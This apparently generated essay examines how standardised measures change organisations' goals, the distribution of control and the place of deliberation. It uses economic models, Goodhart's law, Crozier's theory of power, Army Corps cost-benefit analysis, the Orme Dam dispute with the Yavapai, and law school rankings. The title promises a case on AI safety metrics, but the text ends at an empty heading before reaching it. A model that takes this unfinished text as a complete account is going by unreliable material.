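# How standardised measurement changes an organisation's goals and who controls it, with the case of safety metrics in AI companies

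## What a standard measure is, and three claims about its effects

A standardised measure is a number, category or data system that people produce by the same rules wherever they use it, so that they can compare the results. Examples include school test scores, credit ratings, hospital waiting times and crime statistics. The sociologists Timmermans and Epstein observe in *World of Standards* (2010) that standards in general are meant to make things equivalent across cultures, periods and places. A measure that achieves this lets a ministry or head office compare places its staff have never visited. AI companies now use such measures when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, so findings from schools and hospitals may apply to them too.

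People who study organisations make three claims about what happens when an organisation adopts a standard measure. First, its goals shift toward whatever the measure records. Second, control passes to its technically skilled members, meaning the people who can build, run, change or interpret the measurement tools. Third, reading off a score replaces deliberation, which is deciding by exchanging reasons, including reasons that nobody can express as numbers. These claims are separate, although writers often combine them. For example, an organisation could pursue a score for years without its analysts gaining any say in its decisions.

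A rising score is not enough to show that goals have shifted. Staff may have become better at the whole job, or leaders may have changed the goals first and then picked a measure to match. Better evidence would be a shift of time, money or posts away from unmeasured work that people used to value. If that work keeps its resources while the score rises, the claim fails for that case.

The evidence on control comes from particular decisions, such as those about budgets, hiring and vetoes. The claim is stronger if analysts start making decisions that managers or professionals used to make. It is weaker if analysts still only respond to requests, or if outsiders use the figures to limit the experts' discretion.

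The claim about deliberation is the hardest to test because it assumes that people deliberated before the measure was adopted. A committee that used to follow its chairman's hunch loses very little deliberation when it starts following a score. A record of people giving kinds of reasons that later stopped mattering would support the claim. Continued argument, including argument about how to calculate the score, would count against it.

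### How a measure becomes standard

Suppose a city wants to know how much people use its ten branch libraries. Someone first has to decide who counts as a visitor, including whether to count a toddler in a pushchair or a man who comes in to get out of the rain. Every branch then has to collect its data in the same format, with the same door counter and the same monthly return. Until that happens, each branch counts in its own way and the city has no standard measure. Afterwards, head office can compare the scores, and a list ranking the branches by visits begins to circulate. Finally, the city attaches consequences to the ranking, for example by using it to allocate staff posts, although the ranking alone may be enough of a consequence for a branch manager who minds coming last. By this stage, hardly anyone remembers the decision about who counts as a visitor.

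The library also illustrates four terms from the research literature. *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines *commensuration* as the comparison of different entities by a common metric. The library's counter turns a story hour for twenty children into twenty visits and a jobseeker's afternoon at a computer into one. *Reactivity* is a change in people's behaviour caused by being measured. For example, a librarian who knows about the counter moves the story hour from the park into the library. Reactivity can do good, as when a low winter count leads a branch to fix its heating.

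*Goal displacement* occurs when an organisation replaces its original aim with a means or indicator that was meant to serve that aim. The branch stops taking books to housebound readers, who don't count as visitors, and its staff begin to speak of visits as the purpose of a library. *Decoupling* is adopting a measure for show while making decisions in another way. For example, the branches report their visits every month, but the council still sets opening hours according to which neighbourhood complains most. Decoupling is a problem for all three claims, since a measure that nobody uses to make decisions may barely change goals, control or deliberation.

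### Why effort moves toward what is measured

Goal displacement does not require anyone to be lazy or dishonest, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the staff of one branch have 10 units of effort to divide between measured work *m*, which brings people into the branch, and unmeasured work *u*, such as deliveries to housebound readers. Suppose also that the branch's true value is √m + √u. The square roots mean that each further unit of effort spent on one kind of work adds less than the one before, so neglecting either kind lowers the branch's value. The best split is even, which gives √5 + √5, or about 4.47.

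Now suppose the rewards give the measured part three times the weight of the unmeasured part. The staff do best by maximising 3√m + √u. At the maximum, a little more effort would earn the same reward in either kind of work. That happens when √m is three times √u, so *m* is nine times *u* and the staff choose 9 and 1. The measured part rises from 2.24 to 3, which head office sees as an improvement of about a third, while true value falls to 3 + 1 = 4.

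| Weight on measured work | Effort (m, u) | Measured part | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 8, 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 9, 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 9.9, 0.1 | 3.15 | 3.46 |

The example assumes that total effort stays at 10. If the reward also raised total effort to 12.5 units, the same nine-to-one split would bring true value back to 4.47. The result therefore depends a good deal on whether people had effort to spare before the measure was introduced. Roughly speaking, advocates of performance pay believe they did, and critics doubt it.

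Models of this type go back to *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), which illustrated the problem with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect pupils' curiosity, creative thinking and practice in speaking and writing in favour of the narrow skills tested, and thought a fixed wage would be better. The standard economic model of the time could not represent the opponents' worry because it assumed that a worker has one task and one output.

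Holmstrom and Milgrom gave the worker several tasks. The worker chooses a list of efforts *t*, at a personal cost C(t), and the employer receives a benefit B(t). The employer cannot observe the efforts directly, only a set of signals x = μ(t) + ε, where μ(t) is what the efforts contribute and ε is random error. The wage is αᵀx + β: a fixed sum β plus the signals, each multiplied by a weight in α. The worker then picks the efforts that maximise αᵀμ(t) − C(t). Knowing this, the best the employer can do is to choose the weights that maximise

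B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

where *r* is the worker's aversion to risk and Σ describes the size of the errors and how they move together. The last term is the cost of making somebody's income depend on noisy signals. Holmstrom and Milgrom mostly study the case in which the worker's cost depends only on total effort, so that a higher reward for one task is bound to draw some attention away from the others.

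It follows that the harder it is to measure the other activities competing for a worker's time, the less reason an employer has to reward any one activity. A fixed wage can be the best contract even when one task can be measured well. An employer can also split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person on strong incentives and the rest to somebody else. In the library, one employee might run the events programme on a bonus while another does the deliveries on a salary. Where rewards would not work, the employer can forbid distracting activities.

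The model does not make goal displacement inevitable. It shows how an employer who foresees the problem can limit it, and it may explain why so many firms pay flat salaries. The evidence in the article also mostly concerns the arrangements firms choose. For example, electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff when part of a seller's performance is hard to measure. That fits the theory of contracts, but it does not directly show workers shifting effort away from unmeasured work. A more relevant case, though only an anecdote, is that of a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

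Goodhart's law and Campbell's law are two short statements of the same problem. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, held that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once officials use it for control. In the effort example, the regularity is that true value is exactly twice the measured part, whatever the total effort, as long as every branch splits its effort evenly. Head office can then safely infer the value from the measured part. After the reward, that rule would give a value of 6 for a measured part of 3, but the actual value is 4. Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell in the same decade, also covers harm to the work itself. It holds that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more they will corrupt the indicator and distort the process it was meant to monitor. Neither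 law specifies the size of the effect or the threshold at which it begins, so both are better as warnings than as predictions.

Goal displacement in the full sense means that staff come to mistake the score for the aim. The arithmetic does not show this, since the staff in the example may still know that deliveries matter and regret dropping them. The American sociologist Robert Merton thought that the discipline of a rule-bound office produces this state of mind by itself. Michel Crozier, in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his 1964 book on French bureaucracy, thought it was more strategic. He argued that groups of equals treat their own partial objective as an end in itself because this strengthens their position against other groups, and that they put pressure on any member who does not go along. He added that many large private firms had many impersonal and petty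 rules without much of this ritual attachment to them, since an employee there gets ahead by joining other groups and showing a grasp of wider goals. If he is right, the same measure could displace goals in an organisation with isolated departments and have little such effect in one where people move between departments.

### Why control might pass to the people who run the tool

Crozier is also the main source for the claim about control. In the 1950s he studied two French state bodies, a postal cheque centre in Paris and the tobacco factories, and he treated power as a relationship between people, not a possession. The sociologist Musselin (2024) summarises his view in *Michel Crozier*. Others have power over us when we have no choice but to act as they expect, and people who depend less on others can be less predictable, which lets them bargain.

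The argument starts with how rules limit managers' power. In both organisations, competitive examinations governed promotion from one category of staff to another, and seniority largely decided who got which job within a category. A supervisor who cannot favour one subordinate over another has little to bargain with and can only check that people follow the rules. Subordinates lose initiative but gain protection from arbitrary treatment. Decisions that the rules do not cover are made higher up, by people too far removed from those affected to be pressured by them or to know the problem first-hand.

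But no set of rules removes every uncertainty. Crozier argued that whoever controls a remaining uncertainty gains power over everyone whose situation depends on it, and that this power is greater when fewer uncertainties remain. In the tobacco factories, the main remaining uncertainty was when machines would break down. Only the maintenance workers could repair them, so production workers and their supervisors had to wait for the maintenance workers, regardless of formal rank.

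A standardised measure could work in the same way. It reduces the branch librarian's discretion, because her opinion about which services matter is now weighed against a figure. It also creates new uncertainties, such as why the count at one branch dropped in March or whether the new counter reads high. If one analyst can resolve these and the allocation of posts depends on her answer, branch managers will try to win her favour. But Crozier argued that experts are powerful only as long as nobody can reduce their own task to rules. Once a supplier sells a counter that corrects its own errors, the analyst loses this influence.

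Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971), in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*, used this idea to explain why some departments have more say than others. They traced power to the division of labour rather than to personalities, and argued that it depends on a combination of three things: how well a department copes with uncertainty, how hard it would be to replace, and how central it is, meaning how much other departments' work depends on its own. However well she copes with uncertainty, an analyst has little power if the city could replace her within a week or if no decision depends on her figures.

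The team tested the theory in small breweries and then in packaging factories, chosen because each had the same easily understood departments. In *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations*, a 1989 recollection, Hickson reported that the results were clear. He thought the paper succeeded because it drew together intuitively obvious ideas in a usable form. Small breweries are easy to compare, but they are very different from organisations whose members disagree about what the work is for. In *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, a later test, Saunders (1990) used questionnaires and interviews with 54 administrators at five universities. The results partially supported a modified version of the theory, in which control of the critical uncertainties alters how strongly power is related to its supposed sources.

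There is also a theoretical objection. In *A sociological critique of an organizational theory of power*, Clegg argued that recasting the idea of a strategic contingency does not protect the theory from the kind of criticism already made of "contingency" models of organisation, including John Child's complaint that they neglect power processes. That complaint is a strong one when applied to measures. The theory assumes that some uncertainty is critical and is concerned with who handles it, but whoever decided to count visits also decided which uncertainties would matter and whose skills would be in demand. On this view, the analyst's influence may be real but still derive from that earlier decision.

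Two rival views start from cases rather than a general theory. The historian Theodore Porter argues that using numbers restrains experts, because officials whom outsiders distrust replace their own judgement with public rules of calculation. The organisational researcher Stephen Barley found that outcomes depend on the setting, since the same new machine changed who had authority in different ways at two hospitals.

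### Why argument might give way to a score

The claim about deliberation rests on commensuration. While a story hour and a jobseeker's afternoon are treated as different kinds of thing, anyone who wants to cut one for the sake of the other has to give reasons. Once both are counted as visits, the meeting can decide by comparing twenty with one. A reason that the count leaves out, such as the fact that the jobseeker has nowhere else to go, becomes irrelevant to the decision, so nobody has to rebut it. This is one way to see why Espeland and Stevens treat commensuration as a mode of power, and why they think it matters a good deal when somebody calls a thing incommensurable and so refuses to have it put on a common scale.

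It is less clear that a standard measure ends the arguing. People may instead argue about how to count, such as whether a home delivery should count as three visits. It then matters a great deal who attends the meetings where this is decided and who can follow the discussion. If only the technically skilled members can follow it, the loss of deliberation and the shift of control are almost the same event. A common figure can also make new arguments possible. A resident who knows nothing about librarianship can still ask why her branch has half the visits of the next one and the same number of staff. Discussion before the measure was not always open or fair either, and may have favoured the best speakers or the people who had known the chief librarian longest.

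Cases as unlike as a dam, a law school and an AI laboratory are hard to compare unless one puts the same questions to each of them. Four will do:

1. Who made the measure? It may have been the organisation itself, a regulator, a magazine or a software supplier, and some of these are easier than others for the people being measured to argue with.
2. Which goals moved? The answer should name the work that gained and the work that lost, and say whether people changed only what they did or also what they thought the work was for.
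3. Who gained or lost control, and over which decisions?
4. What kind of discussion did the measure replace? It could have been a real exchange of reasons, a professional's private judgement, an order from above, or no discussion at all.

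## Cost-benefit analysis in United States dam planning

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a project's expected gains and costs in money and compares the totals. In the United States it developed inside the agencies that planned dams, levees and canals, where engineers practised it before economists joined in (Porter, 2007, *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem*). The central agency was the Army Corps of Engineers, a part of the army that also plans civilian works on rivers and harbours. Its history, which Porter gives in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), helps to explain why an organisation would bind itself to a standard measure. A later dispute over a dam in Arizona, which the sociologist Wendy Espeland studied from inside the government's planning team, is better evidence of how such a measure affects the people subject to it.

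### How the Corps counted benefits and costs

In 1927 Congress directed the Corps to survey every major river basin in the country for navigation, hydropower, irrigation and flood control. According to the National Academies' *Analytical Methods and Approaches for Water Resources Project Planning* (2004), the Corps did some counting of benefits and costs in these surveys to discipline its growing programmes. The Flood Control Act of 1936 then made a formal analysis compulsory by allowing the federal government to take part in a flood-control project only if the benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", exceeded the estimated costs. Under that rule it did not matter who gained and who paid, which became important in Arizona.

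Porter described the act as an effort by Congress "to control its own bad habits". An interviewee in a U.S. Army Corps of Engineers oral history explained why members might want such a rule. A congressman with a possible project in his own district cared little about its ratio of benefits to costs, but colleagues from elsewhere did not want to pay for it unless they were sure it was a good investment.

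The main benefit of flood control is the damage it prevents. If a flood of a certain size comes once in fifty years on average and does $10 million of damage, preventing it is worth $200,000 a year. The engineers add figures calculated the same way for floods of other sizes. They then have to compare these yearly benefits with a cost that falls mostly at the start. A dam that costs $20 million and brings in $1 million of benefits a year for fifty years passes at an interest rate of 3 per cent, because those benefits are worth about $25.7 million today. At 7 per cent they are worth $13.8 million, so the same dam fails.

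Canals and river channels raised a different problem because the Corps estimated their benefits from railway rates, according to *Waterway Criteria*, an article in the magazine Resources. Suppose that a shipper pays a railway $5 to move a ton of grain and would pay $3 to send it by barge. A million tons a year then gives an annual benefit of $2 million, so a waterway costing $1 million a year appears worthwhile. But a railway with a new competitor may cut its rate to $3.50. The saving then falls to 50 cents a ton, or $500,000 a year, which is half of what the waterway costs. According to the article, neglecting likely rate cuts inflated forecasts of barge traffic and led to waterways that stayed underused. The Chief of Engineers improved the procedures in 1964 but kept railway rates as the basis, because nobody had found a good way to work out the railways' real costs.

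### How disputes over the figures led to uniform rules

Early in the twentieth century, most people accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority, so it had little need for standard methods. Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis* dates the change to about 1940, when utility companies and railways began to challenge the figures. Both had money at stake, since a federal dam might sell electricity and a federal waterway carried freight. Jerome Ravetz, who reviewed Porter's book in *In Numbers We Trust* (1997), adds that the disputes with railways were more about the quality of the expert witnesses than the details of the arithmetic.

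Rival agencies did more damage, because they had their own engineers and calculations. The Bureau of Reclamation, which builds dams to irrigate the dry western states, counted benefits in ways that suited irrigation, while the Corps counted them in ways that suited flood control. The two agencies clashed over Pine Flat Dam on the Kings River in California, which would both prevent floods and store water for farms. The Corps proposed it as a flood-control project, and the Bureau wanted it as a reclamation project. Under reclamation law, each landowner could receive water for at most 160 acres, so large farmers had reason to favour the Corps. In 1972, the court in *United States v. Tulare Lake Canal Company* was still trying to settle whether the limit applied, and remarked that Congress had said so much about the dam that every party could find support in the record.

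The agencies first tried to negotiate a common method. Their joint committee had no budget or legal standing and could only advise. The Corps interviewee recalled that "everybody was doing it different". Porter argues that when negotiation failed, the agencies had to justify their makeshift techniques with economic theory, which turned local office habits into general principles. In 1965 the government formed a Water Resources Council, made up mainly of cabinet secretaries. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, the council's principles came to govern the calculations that agencies had to send to Congress with each plan.

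Control over the rules was worth fighting for, because an official who could change how the Corps valued canals could influence which ones were approved without needing a veto over each project. In 1966 the White House proposed to let the new Secretary of Transportation rewrite the standards for transport investments, including the Corps's. Sixteen members of Congress wrote to President Johnson about the Corps's standards, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's notes on the dispute.

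### Why experts accept rules that bind them

Porter argues that officials and professionals adopt strict numerical rules mainly when they are weak, meaning that outsiders distrust them and can make trouble for them. A trusted expert can simply say that a dam is worth building, but a distrusted one needs a method that appears to give the same answer whoever applies it. Engineers who publish such a method lose some discretion, because they can no longer easily make an exception for a case that the method handles badly.

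Porter discusses this drawback in *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Florin. He says that experts left to themselves would make adjustments and exceptions, and that being allowed to depart from the rules is itself a form of power. Accountants and public engineers often lacked the credibility to depart from them. Porter also defends the rules. If a welfare office lets a few officials decide by their own sense of need, they may favour people close to them, and people whom others see as different are likely to fare worst.

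Porter mainly contrasts the American engineers with French state engineers, who faced similar pressure to turn their judgement into rules that anyone could apply. The French engineers were able to calculate benefits, and one of them, Jules Dupuit, worked out in 1844 how to value a bridge by what its users would be willing to pay. But according to Hagendijk's review of the book, Porter attributes their success in resisting fixed rules to their position as a professional elite inside a centralised state. They could treat an economic calculation as one consideration among several, while American engineers had to defend theirs before Congress, a railway's lawyers and another agency's engineers. Porter finds a similar difference between British actuaries, who persuaded the government to rely on their judgement, and American accountants, who failed to do so a century later.

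These comparisons make the thesis plausible, but there are only a few of them, and the countries differ in many ways besides how much people trusted experts. The Corps also had allies in Congress and a legendary reputation, so it was not weak in the usual sense, but it had no protection from rivals who could do the same calculations. Exposure to such rivals may be a more exact condition than weakness for adopting uniform rules, and it would explain why the Corps managed without them for as long as few people checked its work.

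The rules also allowed more discretion than their wording implied. Ravetz describes the Corps as maintaining a reputation for impartiality while accommodating the customs of Congress. But the numbers were only partly decoupled from funding decisions. *The Political Economy of Pork*, a statistical study of proposed Corps projects and the funding recommendations of three institutions, found that politicians steered money to favoured places, which significantly reduced efficiency. It also found that economic efficiency and fairness played a large part in the choices.

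There is some evidence that cost-benefit analysis also changed the goals of the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps (2022) has acknowledged that its reliance on the method since the 1980s led it to undervalue environmental and social benefits, and so to judge nature-based flood protection unfairly. The National Academies traced the problem to federal guidelines that assume planners can put a price on everything important. However, the Corps had built levees and dams long before it had to calculate a benefit-cost ratio, so the measure probably did more to preserve its preference for them than to create it.

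### The engineers, the analysts and the Yavapai

The Bureau of Reclamation had wanted to build Orme Dam near Phoenix, where the Salt and Verde rivers meet, since the 1940s. Congress authorised the dam in 1968 as part of a plan to bring Colorado River water to central Arizona. Its reservoir would have covered about half of the Fort McDowell reservation, where several hundred people lived, most of them Yavapai. The government had settled them there in 1903, on a small piece of their former land.

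Espeland did fieldwork in the Bureau and on the reservation, searched the archives and worked for a year as a social analyst on the Bureau's study. Her book *The Struggle for Water* (1998) follows the older engineers, the younger analysts and the Yavapai. Her earlier article *Legally Mediated Identity* (1994) focuses on how the analysts' procedure affected the Yavapai case.

Engineers had run the Bureau since its founding in 1902, and the older ones believed in Orme Dam on its technical merits. In the first thirty years of planning, their reports did not mention the Yavapai. The National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed in 1970, eventually changed that. It required every federal agency to publish an environmental impact statement before any major project, comparing several alternatives, including doing nothing. The Bureau was slow to take this seriously, and its first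 statement on the wider project, in 1972, still left the Yavapai out. A 1976 statement on the dam did cover them, but the consultants who wrote it reasoned that a people who had survived earlier forced removals would probably survive this one. The dam's opponents organised largely in response to that argument.

The encyclopedia article *Orme Dam* recounts that President Carter recommended dropping the dam in 1977, but Arizona's members of Congress pressed for it. The next year the Bureau began a new study, the largest and most expensive in its history. Planners, sociologists, biologists and decision experts ran it, and the courts had in effect forced the Bureau to hire them. Few of the engineers could have done their work. The geographer Gilbert White had noticed the same lack of expertise at the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers. In the Corps' oral history *Gilbert F. White*, he says that its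 staff felt unqualified to judge such things as wildlife values or recreational land use, and did not want to produce analyses that outside specialists would criticise.

The analysts had several reasons for wanting a formal procedure. They had to combine very different kinds of information, and they thought the Bureau had previously left out whatever was hard to quantify or unfavourable to dams. They hoped to win back public confidence and to give public opinion a definite place in the decision. They also needed some authority of their own in an agency that disliked the law they were there to carry out. They chose to put everything on a common scale, which the law did not require. Espeland treats this choice as a good illustration of Porter's thesis, since the Bureau badly needed protection against charges of bias.

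### How the procedure worked

The analysts began with the alternatives. *Historic Cultural Resources in Relation to the Central Arizona Water Control Study* describes eight plans, which the Bureau compared on flood control, water storage and other factors. Besides dams, the options included levees, water exchanges and limits on building in the flood plain.

Next came the *attributes*, meaning the consequences that the analysts would predict for every plan. A prediction might concern the height of a flood in Phoenix or the number of people who would have to move. Each attribute then needed a *weight* to show how much it mattered compared with the others. Finally, each plan received a *score* on each attribute, and the analysts multiplied the scores by the weights and added them up. For a plan *a* with *n* attributes, the general form is

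V(a) = w₁s₁(a) + w₂s₂(a) + … + wₙsₙ(a)

where each *w* is a weight and each *s* a score. The Bureau's study was more complicated than this. It expressed economic effects as prices, derived a separate number for public preferences from the trade-offs that people said they would accept, and summarised social effects in what it called a Social Well-Being Account. A small version with invented numbers is enough to show the logic. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the weights add up to 1.

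| Plan | Flood protection (weight 0.4) | Water supply (weight 0.2) | Yavapai keep their land (weight 0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam where the rivers meet | 100 | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Dams elsewhere | 80 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 100 | 40 |

Dams elsewhere score highest in the table. The dam where the rivers meet still scores higher than doing nothing, because the 40 points it gains from flood protection offset the 40 it loses by removing the Yavapai. Anyone who accepts the weights therefore accepts that this flood protection makes up for removing the Yavapai.

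The Yavapai objected to giving the land a number of points that could be weighed against points for other things, and a larger weight on the land would not have answered that objection. It would still have helped them, because doing nothing scores higher than the dam where the rivers meet once the weight passes 0.5. The analysts gave the land's significance a large weight in the social analysis, citing the history of forced removals.

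### Why the Yavapai refused

Before the analysts developed their procedure, the statute on the dam, *43 USC 1522*, already required the Secretary of the Interior to offer fair market value for reservation land, and it provided for compulsory purchase. The Yavapai would not discuss a sum. They told Espeland that being Yavapai depended on a relationship with this particular land, where their ancestors had lived and were buried, and one teenager compared selling it to selling one's mother. To them, neither other land nor any amount of money could replace it.

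Espeland explains the refusal with the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea of *constitutive incommensurables*, things that people must refuse to trade if they are to have a certain relationship at all. Someone who would name a price for a friend does not understand what a friend is. In the same way, weighing the land against flood damage already denied what the Yavapai said about it. Officials often mistook the refusal for a bargaining position. In a review of *The Struggle for Water*, the sociologist Frank Dobbin (1999) compares the exchanges to a comedy routine in which everybody misunderstands everybody else, as the analysts hear a demand for more money and the engineers repeat the benefits of the dam.

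The procedure also had difficulty accounting for the past, because it compared plans by their future consequences. Past events are the same under every plan, so a column for history would add the same number to each total and leave the ranking unchanged. Yet history was a large part of the Yavapai case. In 1875 the army had marched about 1,400 people, most of them Yavapai, some 200 miles through winter mountains to another reservation, and many died. The order that created Fort McDowell included a promise that nobody would force them off their land again. One man asked Espeland, "Where in all these studies do they say 'You shouldn't break a promise?'"

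A longer list of attributes would have improved the study, as a defender of the method could argue, but it still could not have represented the view that a promise rules out certain choices, whatever the gain. Building the dam would break the promise and the other plans would keep it, so an analyst could add a column for promises kept. An analyst could also account for fairness, which Espeland says the Bureau's procedure could not formally represent, by counting losses to the Yavapai separately from gains to Phoenix. But the column for promises would need a weight, and that weight would set how much flood protection justifies breaking a promise.

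The better defence of the method is that the government had to choose something. Refusing to value the land on a common scale did not settle what to do about floods in Phoenix, and thirty years of reports that left out the Yavapai had in effect given their interests a weight of zero. Orme Dam fits Espeland and Stevens's view of commensuration as both a social process and a mode of power. Being included in the analysis gave the Yavapai legal and political recognition they had never had, but it also required them to present themselves as people with a preference whose strength an analyst could estimate.

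### How the dam lost

The Yavapai cooperated with the study because staying out seemed too risky, but they did not rely on it. In September 1981 nearly a hundred of them, about a quarter of the reservation's residents, walked 32 miles to the state capitol in Phoenix over three days, in temperatures of up to 110 degrees Fahrenheit. They named the march after the removal of 1875 and brought the governor a message on a bark scroll, which they had deliberately made hard to file. The march and its sympathetic coverage on television and in newspapers brought back into the dispute a history that the analysts had no category for.

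Later that year James Watt, the Secretary of the Interior, decided against Orme Dam. The Bureau instead adopted Plan 6, which consisted of work at four other sites (Stone and Ayres, 1984, *An Evaluation of Historic Cultural Resources*). Cliff Dam, part of the plan, was dropped in 1987 after environmental groups sued, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation and Arizona*. By 1996 the Bureau had raised Roosevelt Dam by 77 feet, which provided the storage it had once wanted from Orme.

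It is hard to say how much of this the procedure caused. The political scientist Daniel McCool, in his review of *The Struggle for Water*, credits both the tribe and an alienated group of "number-crunching bureaucrats". Espeland thinks that the Bureau would surely have built the dam if the law had not forced it to prepare alternatives, because nobody would have had a compromise to offer. That is a strong argument that the list of plans mattered, but a weaker one that the weights and scores did, since the law did not require them. Watt could have reached the same decision from the list and the news coverage of the march, without any totals.

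The analysts gained authority over the engineers, although a politician still made the final choice. The analysts chose which consequences to study and how to combine them, decisions that engineers would once have made or never considered. The Bureau could not ignore the uncertainty about what would satisfy a court, and the analysts gained some of their power by handling it. The law therefore probably contributed as much to their authority as their technical skill did.

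The case partly contradicts the usual claim that standardised measurement displaces an organisation's goals. A dam is a means of providing water and flood protection, but over forty years the Bureau's engineers had already come to treat this one as an end in itself. Comparing the alternatives with a standard measure helped to weaken that attachment and return attention to the original aims.

The loss of deliberation is also smaller than it first looks, because before 1970 there had been no open exchange of reasons with the Yavapai. Planning had relied on engineers' judgement and lobbying in Washington, and nothing was said about the people living below the dam site. The new procedure opened the discussion to more people and more kinds of effect, but restricted the form in which people could contribute. Its complexity was a further barrier, and some Yavapai thought it drew attention away from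 the simple fact that the dam would destroy their way of life. Elsewhere, too, politicians have made up for some of what analysts left out. In the dispute over Tocks Island, a proposed dam on the Delaware River, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences found that politicians considered values missing from the supporting analysis.

Cost-benefit analysis did not reliably settle arguments either. In the Chehalis Basin of Washington state, where people have quarrelled over flood control for more than a century, it failed to ease the deadlock and even contributed to it, according to a Cato Institute study. At Fort McDowell, the community still celebrates Watt's decision with a pow-wow every year. But the Bureau kept the method, and by 1994 Espeland found such decision techniques more widespread than ever, inside and outside the agency.

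## Magazine rankings of American law schools

American law schools had no say in the ranking that came to matter most to them, whereas the Bureau of Reclamation chose its own method of scoring dams. The magazine U.S. News & World Report has published the law school ranking since 1990. It ranked only the top 25 or 50 schools in most fields, but it placed every accredited law school on one scale. No other law school ranking was nearly as influential.

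The main study of its effects is *Rankings and Reactivity*, which Espeland and another sociologist, Michael Sauder, published in the American Journal of Sociology in 2007. They held 136 open-ended interviews, in two waves of 66 and 70, with people from 70 of the roughly 190 accredited schools. They also visited seven schools and used application data to support what they heard.

### How a school could raise its score

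According to *Do Rankings Matter?* (Sauder and Lancaster, 2006), reputation made up 40 per cent of a school's score in those years, the selectivity of admissions 25 per cent, graduates' success in finding work 20 per cent and the school's resources 15 per cent. *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?* reports that the reputation figure came from surveys of academics, which counted for 25 per cent, and of judges and lawyers, which counted for 15. Selectivity combined the entering class's median score on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) (12.5 per cent), its median undergraduate grades (10 per cent) and the proportion of applicants the school accepted (2.5 per cent). The number of books in the library counted for 0.75 per cent of the score.

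The magazine added up each school's points and calculated its score as a percentage of the top school's total. If Yale had the most points, with 22, and the University of Alabama had 10.4, Yale scored 100 and Alabama 47.3. Until 2003, the magazine ranked the top 50 schools individually and sorted the rest into three lower tiers.

Suppose a school gets 50 out of 100 on every component, so its weighted total is also 50. Before the next edition, it makes three changes. It moves scholarship money from students who need it to applicants with high LSAT scores. It persuades 400 more people with no real chance of admission to apply, so its 600 offers now go to 25 per cent of applicants instead of 30. Finally, it gives ten of its 200 latest graduates a few weeks' work around the date when the magazine counts jobs, which raises its employment rate from 85 to 90 per cent. Suppose each change adds ten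 marks to the component it affects.

| Component | Weight | Before | After | Gain in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median LSAT | 0.125 | 50 | 60 | 1.25 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.025 | 50 | 60 | 0.25 |
| Graduates' employment | 0.20 | 50 | 60 | 2.00 |

The total rises to 53.5, although the teaching has not changed. A gain of that size can matter a lot because most schools' scores are close together in the middle of the scale. Sauder and Lancaster found that the magazine drew some of its sharpest divisions there, including the one between the numbered schools and the second tier. About 68 per cent of schools changed rank in a typical year, mainly because tiny differences in score could reorder them.

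The weights had no deeper justification. Jeffrey Stake built a website where students could choose their own weights, and small changes reordered the schools considerably. In a 1998 study for the Association of American Law Schools, however, Stephen Klein and Laura Hamilton found that the median LSAT score alone could account for 90 per cent of the differences in rank. But schools with high test scores also tend to have good reputations and plenty of money, so a school that raised only its median score could not count on a large rise in rank.

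### Self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration

Espeland and Sauder explain the ranking's influence by two mechanisms. One is the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, Merton's term for a false belief that comes true because people act on it. If one of two equally good schools falls a few places by chance and strong applicants then avoid it, its next class will be weaker and it will deserve the lower place. Universities may have the same effect by giving more money to departments that rank well. Schools also make the ranking truer by changing themselves to fit its definition of a good school.

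The reputation surveys could have a similar effect, since few people know enough about 190 schools to rate them and many may rely on last year's list. The evidence is mixed. *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?* describes an "echo effect", in which past rankings influence the data the magazine collects for the next ranking. But Richard Schmalbeck, in a 2001 study that Sauder and Lancaster discuss, found that a drop in rank did not lower a school's reputation score the following year.

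Sauder and Lancaster measured how the rankings affected applicants by comparing each school with itself in different years between 1996 and 2003. This controlled for anything constant about a school, such as its location or long-established prestige. Among the top 50, each place gained brought nearly 19 more applications. It also raised the share of applicants with an LSAT score of 160 or more by 0.13 percentage points, and the share of admitted students who enrolled by 0.18 points. Schools in turn accepted a smaller share of their applicants, by 0.2 points for each place they rose. In the lower tiers, moving up or down made no significant difference to the number of applications.

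The University of Wisconsin's law school dropped from 23rd to 43rd in the rankings in 1997, and the next year its applications fell by nearly 20 per cent, from 1,915 to 1,536. Applications to top-tier schools were falling by an average of 9 per cent anyway, so the ranking can explain only about half of the decline. The number of applicants with high LSAT scores fell from 614 to 444.

Many deans feared a spiral in which a fall in rank leads to weaker applicants and so to another fall. Sauder and Lancaster concluded that such a spiral exists, because a school whose share of high-scoring applicants rose by one percentage point later rose about half a place in the rankings. Their figures suggest that the spiral is weak, since a fall of 20 places would reduce a school's share of these applicants by about 2.6 percentage points, which would lower its rank by roughly one more place. Donors, employers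 or university presidents could make the spiral stronger, but the study did not measure their reactions.

The other mechanism is commensuration, which puts different kinds of things on a single scale. A school that trains lawyers for poor clients and one that supplies large corporate firms do different jobs, and an applicant might reasonably refuse to call either better, but the ranking orders them anyway. It also makes every school a competitor of every other, and lets a trustee who knows nothing about legal education see that this year's rank is worse than last year's. Sauder later suggested grouping schools by mission, so that a school serving low-income communities would compete with others like it.

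### What changed inside the schools

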